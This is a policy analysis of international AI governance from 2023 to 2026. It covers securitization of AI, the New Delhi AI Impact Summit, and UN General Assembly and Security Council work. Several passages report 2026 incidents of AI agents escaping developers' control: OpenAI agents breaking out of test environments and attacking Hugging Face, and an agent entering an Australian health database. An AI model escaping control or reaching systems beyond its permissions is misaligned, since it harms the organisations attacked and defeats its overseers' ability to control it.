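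The commission published several reports, and it is unclear which one Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded. Their reference list gives the interim report of November 2019, not the better-known final report of March 2021. Yet they count 696 references to China in it, which seems a lot for a document of about a hundred pages; the final report has more than 750. If they coded the final report by mistake, the contrast between the commission and the White House would still hold, but one of their main threat-based texts would date from Biden's presidency, which would weaken the case for a difference between the parties.

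The study has other limits. It covers only 25 texts, all about the United States, and its main comparison rests on one document from each side. The two documents differ in author, year and president, so the percentages can't show which of these caused the difference. Part of the result was also predictable, since a commission that Congress asked to study defence will naturally write about the military. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no check on whether a second coder would have tagged the passages the same way. Both work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which funded the research. They measured only the wording of the texts and did not examine what governments did afterwards.

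All the texts predate Trump's return to office, so the events of 2025 are a small test of their two explanations. The American institute stayed inside the same standards agency, whose mandate had encouraged the language of risk, but after the change of president the department overseeing it wrote about adversaries and dominance. In this case the party in power seems to have mattered more than the institution.

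### The race as an argument against regulation

In Paris, Vance said that regulation could kill the AI industry and that hostile regimes were using AI against free countries. Together these claims suggest that a country that regulates will lose to one that doesn't. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and traces it from politicians to companies. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. Supporters of the ban said that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one.

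According to Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, the argument works only if three things are true. A lead must last long enough to be worth something, regulation must slow companies down a lot, and the speed gained must be worth more to national security than the safety lost. Abiri rejects all three:

- On the lead, the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
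- On the cost, research on environmental rules has found that they do little harm to competitiveness and sometimes encourage innovation.
- On the benefit, unregulated AI makes disinformation and biological weapons easier for everyone, including the adversary.

The point about lasting leads has held up fairly well, since the best Chinese models were only some months behind in late 2026. But a defence ministry may value even a few months, especially if AI begins to speed up its own development. Whether the point about cost holds depends on the rule. A duty to report test results probably costs a large company very little, while a duty to stop training could make it lose the lead, and we can't learn much about that from evidence on car exhausts or factory emissions. Abiri's third point is the strongest, because it starts from national security as the goal and still leads to the opposite conclusion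 from Vance's.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, make a similar argument from Cold War history in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, devised some of the first methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power the public should accept. He proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of ordinary daily dangers. The United States set strict limits even though it was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a race with China does not justify dropping such limits for military AI, where unreliable systems would mainly hurt the side that uses them.

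They accuse both AI companies and AI safety organisations of using a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks to decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable. In a democracy, they argue, elected politicians and regulators should decide that. This is a fair complaint about the Seoul commitments, under which companies set their own thresholds. Calling loss of control speculative is harder to defend after the 2026 reports of AI agents that escaped their developers' control.

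### When national measures protect everyone

National security can also be a reason to regulate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply to the critics of securitization that a state acting only in its own interest may still make others safer, for example by requiring its developers to guard model weights or build in safeguards against biological weapons. They think guarding weights could also make AI progress less likely to accelerate out of control.

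Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue that states could deal with a shared danger separately at first and cooperate later on whatever they can't solve alone. A government already has the agencies, laws and budget to act at home, whereas a treaty takes years of talks. Their example is biological weapons, which the United States gave up partly to keep them from spreading to adversaries, before states negotiated the 1972 convention. They say that this left the world with less risk of biological attack, which is doubtful given the Soviet programme. The example supports their claim that national decisions can lead to a treaty, though a treaty without inspectors may not make the world safer.

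Guarding weights does not help when developers publish them for anyone to download. Strict secrecy can also keep out independent researchers and foreign institutes that might find faults. And a government that feels its lead is secure from theft may be more willing to race. In his essay, Aschenbrenner calls for both much tighter security in American laboratories and an all-out effort to stay ahead of China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

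National security measures can be judged partly by whom they restrain. Tests, safeguards and secure storage restrain a country's own developers and benefit everyone. Measures that restrain only rivals may slow the spread of dangerous models, but they also show a rival that it is considered the enemy.

Since Trump's return, the United States has kept binding controls on chips for China, though it has loosened them to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips there. It has been more lenient with its own companies, revoking the requirement to report on large training runs and then relying on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, after the reports of AI systems escaping control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, according to ABC News, his administration had not explained how it would monitor this.

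## New Delhi, February 2026: AI as development

India co-hosted the Paris summit and then hosted the next one, which it named the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000, while Brookings, an American think tank, puts it at 300,000. Most attendees came for the talks and the exhibition and had no part in the agreement that governments reached.

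### Why India chose "impact"

IndiaAI, the government programme behind the summit, gave its reasons in a background note. Governments had already adopted many sets of AI principles, in the G20, the United Nations and elsewhere, but a few countries and companies still held most of the computing power, data and expertise, and the gap was widening. India wanted visible results and hoped developing countries could use AI to skip stages that richer countries had gone through, because multilingual systems can bring services to people older software never reached.

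The theme suited India's position too. The countries that build or test the most capable models have the most to contribute to a summit about frontier safety, and India is not a leader in either. India carries more weight at a summit about using AI, because it has 1.4 billion people and already runs digital payment and identity systems on a very large scale. Singh and colleagues describe New Delhi as a chance for India to promote a "third way" between the major AI powers.

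IndiaAI organised the agenda under three principles, which it called sutras, Sanskrit for "threads". "People" covered skills, languages, accessibility and trustworthy systems. "Planet" covered AI's energy use and its value for climate work and science. "Progress" covered sharing data, computing power and models, and using AI in health, farming, education and government. Seven working groups, called chakras, did the detailed work. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India chaired all seven, with co-chairs from other countries.

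The plan still covered safety, but IndiaAI treated it as a problem of access. The working group on "safe and trusted AI" saw the harm as poor countries lacking the tools to oversee AI, such as software that audits algorithms, detects bias or tests a model before release. IndiaAI warned that if only rich countries have these tools, the world will end up with "a two-tiered global governance system". The proposed remedy was to share the tools instead of relying only on regulation that "may stifle innovation". Poor countries do lack these tools, but sharing them leaves the countries that use AI to check it and requires little of the companies that build it.

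### What the governments endorsed

Four of the seven themes had new names by the time governments endorsed the declaration.

| Theme in IndiaAI's plan | Heading in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | Access for Social Empowerment |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI |
| Resilience | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency |
| Social Good | Economic Growth and Social Good |

The full text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "inclusive", "sustainable" or "rights", and it does not mention "developing countries" or "the Global South". The changes closely fit the American objections to the Paris text, although the final version does not show who asked for them.

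The declaration can be read like a security text, by looking for the referent object (what is to be protected), the danger and the remedy. It is meant to help "humanity", all countries and their citizens. The harm is that people cannot afford AI or lack the connectivity, research facilities and skills to gain access to it. The only problem that governments attribute directly to AI is its growing demand for energy and natural resources. They come closest to naming a danger when they remark that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

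The declaration does not identify anyone as responsible for the harm. It leaves out the complaint in IndiaAI's note that resources and capabilities were in the hands of "select nations and corporations", so the gap between countries seems to have no cause. This omission probably made the text easier for those corporations' home governments to accept.

The remedies are light. The signatories "take note" of seven initiatives and documents, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without adopting them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in under 1,000 words. The signatories assign no government, company or international body a task with a deadline. For the firms that build AI, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". This is ordinary politics in the sense used by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, because the signatories neither invoke an emergency nor request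 special powers.

About a quarter of the governments went further and endorsed separate, optional documents. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), an article in an Indian nationalist magazine that is favourable to the host, lists 24 endorsers for the principles on skills and 22 each for a charter on sharing AI resources, a guidance note on governance and a set of principles on energy-efficient AI.

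### Ninety states

Sources disagree about the number of endorsers because it rose after the summit. On 21 February it was 88, including international organisations. Three days later it was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to the IANS news agency report *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's website lists 92 endorsers, made up of 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

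This table extends the earlier count of countries, again treating Armenia and Cyprus as European.

| Region | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 34 | 37 |
| North America (US and Canada) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Africa | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rest of Asia | 7 | 9 | 18 |
| Oceania | 1 | 2 | 3 |
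| Total | 28 | 58 | 90 |

The new endorsers at New Delhi were mostly countries of the Global South, which now make up about half of the list, whereas those at Paris had been mostly European. Cuba and Trinidad and Tobago were the first Caribbean island states to endorse one of these texts, and Fiji was the first from the Pacific islands. Among South Asian countries, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka joined India. Africa's share of the endorsing states hardly changed, from 12 per cent in Paris to 13 per cent. Nigeria, which had joined at Bletchley, is not on the list, and neither are South Africa and Pakistan.

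The United States, Britain, China, Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed the declaration, as did Russia, for the first time in the summit series. China's support was mainly formal, since the summit clashed with Chinese New Year and one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

Kulkarni credits this breadth to the change of subject, arguing that rivals can agree on potential benefits more easily than on potential harms. This is partly right, but Paris was also a summit about growth and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign there. The development framing alone can't explain why they signed in New Delhi. The text had also changed. It dropped words that the Americans disliked, stressed national sovereignty and contained no demands. According to 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its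 credibility*, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the summit. He could still endorse the declaration because it doesn't set up any.

### Is going without AI the main harm?

The development framing depends on a judgement about whether flawed AI does more harm than going without it. In a country with enough doctors, teachers and judges, a flawed AI system may be worse than the service it replaces. In a village with no doctor, the alternative may be no care at all, and officials in London or Brussels seldom bear the harm that caution causes there. Singh and colleagues add that countries of the Global South share problems such as overstretched hospitals, poor access to schools and climate shocks, so a solution from one could work in another. Their example is Adalat AI, a tool for courts in India that needs modest resources and suits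 other countries with a common law tradition. Courts in Africa are now trying it out.

The gap may also reinforce itself. Developers train and test models on the languages and habits of existing users, so the models work less well for everyone else, who then have less reason to adopt them.

This is a strong argument against delay, but it leaves out the harm AI can already do to a country without it. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital that has never bought any AI. In 2022 a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency. The attack came before ChatGPT, but the victims did not have to own the attackers' tools to be harmed by them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, observes that exclusion and harmful exposure "unfold in parallel". Singh and colleagues warn that India and some other countries may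 suffer the harms of AI while getting few of the benefits.

Going without AI is no protection against the risks from frontier models, and whether having it reduces those risks depends on what people get access to. Tools that find and repair flaws in a hospital's software do reduce the risk of a cyberattack, and a government that can test models will notice faults that the developer missed. Ordinary access to a chatbot or a diagnostic tool may improve health care a great deal, but it doesn't make the underlying model less able to help someone build a biological weapon or less likely to escape its operators' control. If clinics and ministries come to depend on a few foreign models, a fault in one of them will do more damage.

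Access could reduce frontier risks indirectly. Officials who use and test AI know more when they negotiate about it, and a country with hundreds of millions of users has some power over the companies that want to keep them. India could have used this power to ask for test results before a model's release, as the American and British institutes do, but in New Delhi it asked for usage data and better language tests.

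### The argument that safety helps development

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that poor countries can pursue both safety and innovation. "Global Majority" means roughly the same countries as the Global South. They argue that safety makes innovation last, because it prevents expensive failures and gives users and investors confidence. They wrote five months before the summit and hoped that India would bring the risks of advanced AI back into the discussion.

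Their evidence is uneven. They report that the attack on Costa Rica cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual output, a heavy loss from weak security. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10 per cent of GDP, or 4.12 billion dollars, but those two figures cannot both be right. Africa's combined economy was worth well over 2 trillion dollars that year, so 4.12 billion is far below one per cent of GDP.

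To support the argument about trust, Wiaterek and colleagues point to M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. They think people adopted it so widely because it was secure and had solid institutions behind it. That is plausible, but Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, years before the country had detailed rules for mobile payments. A minister who wants to launch first and regulate later could therefore cite the same case.

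Their other example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than 2 billion dollars and never produced electricity. Wiaterek and colleagues blame a failure to account for local risks and limited engineering capacity. Politics and allegations of corruption also contributed. Still, the Philippines paid for the whole plant before settling whether it was safe, and settling that earlier would have been much cheaper.

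These cases all concern safety that a country can largely provide for itself, by securing its networks, checking a service before it spreads or choosing technology that suits local conditions. In such cases safety and development support each other, and a poor country has good reasons to pay for both. The frontier risks on the agenda at Bletchley are different, because the developer bears the cost of reducing them while everyone benefits. Kenya or Nepal cannot make an American or Chinese company test a model for help with biological weapons. For these risks the argument supports binding duties on the leading developers, which a developing country has strong reasons to want but could not get from the New Delhi text.

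### Promises on computing power, skills, languages and safety

The table rates the main promises based on how the declaration, the companies' commitments and the Indian government describe them. A GPU is a chip that developers use to train and run AI models.

| Subject | Promise | Obligation | Precision | Money | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, all countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | None | Low | None named | None |
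| Computing power, India only | 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 | A national target | High | Indian public programme | Anyone can compare the total with the target |
| Skills | Principles on reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | None | Low | None named | None |
| Languages | Thirteen companies will test models in more languages and settings | Voluntary pledge | Low | None named | None |
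| Data on use | The same companies will publish findings on how people use AI | Voluntary pledge | Medium: a deadline, but companies choose the data | None named | Anyone can see whether they publish |
| Safety | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and tests; a guidance note | None | Low | None named | None |

The most precise promise in the table applies only to India. According to Kulkarni, the country had more than 38,000 GPUs in its public programme at the time and was adding 20,000. Even with those additions, it would be about 42,000 short of the target that Singh and colleagues report. The charter offers other countries a framework for access to computing power, but no chips. A proposal for regional computing power at the Bridgetown summit in November addressed the same need.

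Investors made much larger promises, mostly to India. Reliance Industries pledged 110 billion dollars over seven years and Adani Enterprises 100 billion by 2035, mostly for AI infrastructure, and Google announced a 15-billion-dollar AI centre in Visakhapatnam. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The Paris summit had a similar outcome. At both summits, the development framing brought private money to the host country, while poorer participating countries received documents.

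The most practical result for developing countries may be the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of AI projects that already work. Each entry lists a project's results, partners, costs and staffing needs, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. Carnegie India's scholars disclose that their institution helped build the Commons. They think it should also record failed projects, which would be at least as useful to a ministry with a small budget.

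### What became of safety and of the companies' promises

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each summit's main text and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Sinha (2026), in Tech Policy Press, saw the New Delhi summit as the logical conclusion of the move from safety to innovation that began in Paris.

The word count exaggerates the decline, because safety had a larger place in the preparations for New Delhi than it had in Paris. Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on safety, and the Indian organisers insisted the safety and security of frontier models would "remain on the table", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. The group produced the Trusted AI Commons, and the summit's other outputs included a framework on child safety. But this work concerned tools that countries could use on AI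 systems, and nobody asked developers to account for what they had promised in Seoul.

Researchers also used the summit to launch a Global South AI Safety Research Network. According to Digital Watch's session summary, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Abhishek Singh of India's AI programme said one reason for the network is that developers test most models in English, although India alone has 22 official languages. Philip Thigo, a Kenyan ambassador, called the network "timely but also late" because others had long shut the Global South out of safety discussions. Language is probably where development and safety fit together best. A model that has had little testing in Hausa or Tamil may be less useful to people who speak those languages, and its safeguards may fail in those languages without anyone noticing.

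The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, was again on the margins of the summit. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) describes an event about the report at the Canadian embassy, and the venue shows that the report was not central to the official programme. Brookings finds that events outside the main programme have become the established place for people who work on AI safety and ethics.

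The companies' role changed more than the governments' did. In Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and, in the extreme, to give up a product. In New Delhi, thirteen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian firm Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can better understand the effects on jobs and productivity, and to improve their tests in neglected languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes how much flexibility the companies keep over the language tests. Both promises are worth having, but neither could require a company to give up a product, as the fourth promise at Seoul could.

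### Who set the agenda, and for whom

Critics of the summit made three separate complaints, about companies, about the Indian state and about India's own interests.

Government bodies organised about 40 per cent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent, according to Tech Policy Press. Company leaders had a round table and a session with heads of government, while trade unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable. The AI Now Institute makes a similar point about the whole summit series, in which the second day is usually reserved for private talks between governments and industry. Public access only partly made up for this. Kulkarni counts more than 550 events in the months before the summit and stresses that students and the public could attend, but another article in Tech Policy Press concludes that civil society groups gained more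 ways to take part without gaining much influence over the agenda or the results. Their influence was also limited at Bletchley, which far fewer people attended.

Kulkarni defends the companies' role by arguing that they can move faster than governments and shape the technology directly. That is a fair reason to invite them, but it would be a stronger one if they had made more demanding commitments.

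Amnesty International's complaint was about the state. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas contrasts the summit's rhetoric with AI systems in India that, in her view, support authoritarian practices and harm marginalised people. The declaration treats lack of AI as the problem, so it does not obviously address people harmed by the AI their government already uses on them. IndiaAI's plan had mentioned bias and human dignity, but the declaration mentions neither.

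India also used the summit to pursue its own strategic aims, as Britain and France had done. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* had openly called for outcomes "aligned with India's strategic interests". During the week India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. 9DASHLINE considers this closeness to Washington a missed chance to build an alliance of the Global South. India might reply that it needs American chips to share computing power with anyone. But it joined one side's supply coalition in the same week as it offered a "third way" between the powers, and a government in Africa or the Caribbean could fairly ask which commitment would come first.

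India endorsed the principles on energy-efficient AI, but it has no national law on building and running data centres, and developers can build them without a full environmental assessment. Its 2023 guidelines on green data centres are only advisory. Singh and colleagues expect the centres' water use to more than double between 2025 and 2030, and most of the centres are in cities that already lack water. If access to AI is a development goal, it is supposed to help the people in those cities too.

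### After the summit

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House during the summit, predicted little progress on international governance and expected more from smaller and regional meetings. Early results are consistent with that prediction but don't yet prove it. Kulkarni counted 22 countries endorsing the charter on sharing resources at the start of April. Singh and colleagues counted 25 endorsers by the end of the month, but their figure includes international organisations. The Global AI Impact Commons did not yet have a permanent home or stable funding, and Singh and colleagues warned that it would become an unreliable archive unless someone paid for staff to check and update it.

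The companies have until the next summit to publish their findings on how people use AI. Switzerland will host that summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). A Swiss minister announced the dates in July at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and said the participation of developing countries was one of Switzerland's priorities, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

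The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications lists prosperity for all as the first priority and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the second. The plan brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi declaration avoided. "Safe use" is narrower than the safety of frontier models, since it concerns what people do with AI more than what developers build. The office adds that the plan should leave room for new developments. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results.

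## The United Nations and China's offer to developing countries

The 193 UN member states each have a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, whereas the host of a summit chooses the guests and the subject. The Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, although it controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies. The Security Council, where five of the fifteen members have a veto, can bind every state. In 2004, for example, it ordered all governments to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists.

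A government that thinks AI endangers international peace has good reason to go to the Security Council, which exists to deal with such dangers. One that thinks the main harm is lack of access to AI will find more allies in the General Assembly, where developing countries have a large majority. Since 2023, the Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI and founded two institutions, while the Council has held debates.

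### Three resolutions in the General Assembly

The United States drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. China drafted the next one, on building AI capacity in developing countries, which members also adopted without a vote on 1 July. Neither resolution is legally binding or covers military AI.

The American resolution, with more than 120 co-sponsors, covered both safety and development. Governments agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and to help poorer countries gain access to them. They also called on everyone to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and was mainly about training, infrastructure and technical help. It also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which in practice was a criticism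 of American controls on chip exports. China co-sponsored the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one after negotiating changes to it.

Russia tried something similar in November 2026, with a very different result. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian state media report *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (Sputnik, 2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

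| | March 2024 | July 2024 | November 2026, in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China | Russia |
| Support | No vote; over 120 co-sponsors | No vote; over 140 co-sponsors | 79 for, 57 against, 42 abstaining |
| Main concern | Unsafe systems and unequal access | Unequal access | AI as the privilege of a few states and companies |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

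The Russian draft presents AI as a development opportunity throughout and calls for wider access in developing countries, and its sponsor said he had tried to keep politics out of it. Yet only 79 of the UN's 193 members voted for it. The Group of 77 has 134 members, so even if every yes vote except Russia's came from the group, more than fifty of its members voted no, abstained or stayed away. The development framing therefore doesn't unite the Assembly, or even the Global South, by itself. Support also depends on who proposes a text, and many governments have been reluctant to back Russian initiatives since the invasion of Ukraine. Antipov (2026) reported a dispute between Russia and the United States over the draft in *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных. Россия и США поспорили в ООН*.

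### Who wanted AI in the Security Council

The Council has held four formal meetings devoted to AI. Its presidency rotates every month, and the president can propose a subject.

| Date | President | Outside speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
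| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face |

Rich countries called all four meetings. Inquirer's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reported that at the first, China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred expert bodies. Brazil did not object to a debate on military uses, but it warned against treating too much of AI as a security matter and thought the General Assembly was better suited to a long discussion. Developing countries had made a similar complaint about climate change in 2007.

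By September 2025 the main dispute had moved from the choice of forum to whether any international body should govern AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes members as split over whether to govern AI centrally or through national frameworks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

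France called the 2026 Security Council meeting after a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. It adds that on the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

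Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Three years earlier, according to the summary of the Bletchley Park summit, participants had thought that the systems of the time were relatively easy to control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Both warnings were securitizing moves in the full sense, because speakers with authority were addressing the one body that can take exceptional measures for the whole world.

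Their proposals were much milder than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested starting with something all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to check one another's commitments. Most of these proposals concern risk management, and the ban would overlap with states' existing duties under the Biological Weapons Convention and the Council's 2004 order.

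Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the July attack, disagreed about the framing. He argued that fear, human-like descriptions of AI and images from science fiction should not drive decisions. In his view the greatest danger is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few countries or companies and everyone else. He wanted more open-source tools, and he wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in this position, but many developing countries are also concerned about a few countries or companies controlling powerful AI.

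The Council's members disagreed about what it should do:

- France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which brings it within the Council's remit. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age.
- Liberia agreed about the remit. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also warned against both too much and too little regulation.
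- Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, with any international dialogue kept between governments and based on consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported.
- China warned against "digital hegemony" and rival technological camps, and promoted open-source models.
- The United States refused. Worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global structure, Kratsios said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

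Liberia's position suggests that rich and poor states don't divide neatly over security debates. A small country without AI companies may value the Security Council because it is the only UN body that could give orders to a powerful state or its companies. But the United States and China, which are home to nearly all the leading AI developers, can veto any such order. The NPT had a similar weakness, since the five states with disarmament obligations could also block enforcement of them.

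The warnings persuaded some governments but not the American one, whose consent the Council needs. In securitization terms, the speakers won moral but not formal support. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the executives and promised to take the matter to the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. The Council struggles to agree on even ordinary texts when they mention technology. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks that month over the wording on new technology in a statement about terrorism.

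### A scientific panel and a global dialogue

The Assembly's two institutions date from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024. The Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 on how they would work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. Neither covers military AI.

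The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General invites applications and proposes names, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This rule keeps American and Chinese researchers from dominating the Panel, but it also limits the Panel's expertise, since most people who have worked on the largest models come from a handful of companies in those two countries. The co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members review existing research and are not allowed to tell governments what to do.

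When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and forced a vote, which it lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Two years earlier, under a different president, the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Both that resolution and the Panel's terms cover opportunities as well as risks, so the American position on UN bodies seems to depend on the government in office rather than on the framing.

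The Panel had three months to write its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and finished it in time for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its members warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Their concerns included users' mental health, destructive uses and the difficulty of controlling AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). In September the Panel published a brief on AI agents that described the attack on Hugging Face in detail. The Panel, which the Assembly set up to serve all countries, thus presented the risk of losing control of AI to governments that had never sent anyone to a safety summit.

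The Dialogue has produced less. Its rules provide for a two-day meeting each year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In 2026 the co-chairs were the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. Governments do not negotiate a joint declaration, so they did not have to agree on wording in Geneva and took on no obligations there. Participants called in general terms for an inclusive system of governance, for closing the digital divide and for moving from ethical principles to practice. The co-chairs will also look for common ground that governments could use when they review the Compact in 2027.

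Before the meeting, Ressa said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that the United Nations could deal with AI, but asked, "will its Member States move?" Without American support, they would have to act without the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Secretary-General António Guterres has used both framings, depending on where he was speaking. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, he warned that the technology could widen inequality between countries, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. In New York in September, he named runaway AI, climate change and inequality as three existential threats. In November, he told the Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).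 He proposed using both as the basis for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

### How many countries were left out before

Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part in the Dialogue had never joined a discussion of AI governance before. His advisory body found a similar number in September 2024, when it counted the members of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, the OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's treaty talks. It found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the initiatives, while only the G7 members belonged to all seven.

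The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the UN brought in 111 of those 118 countries. The advisory body counted membership of a fixed list of initiatives, which anyone can check. Guterres counted participants who were new to the subject, and his figure is hard to reconcile with the record. By then, 90 states had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, leaving only about 103 UN members that had not, and all 193 had been able to take part in the Assembly's two resolutions of 2024. He must have meant a narrower kind of discussion, perhaps one about rules between governments.

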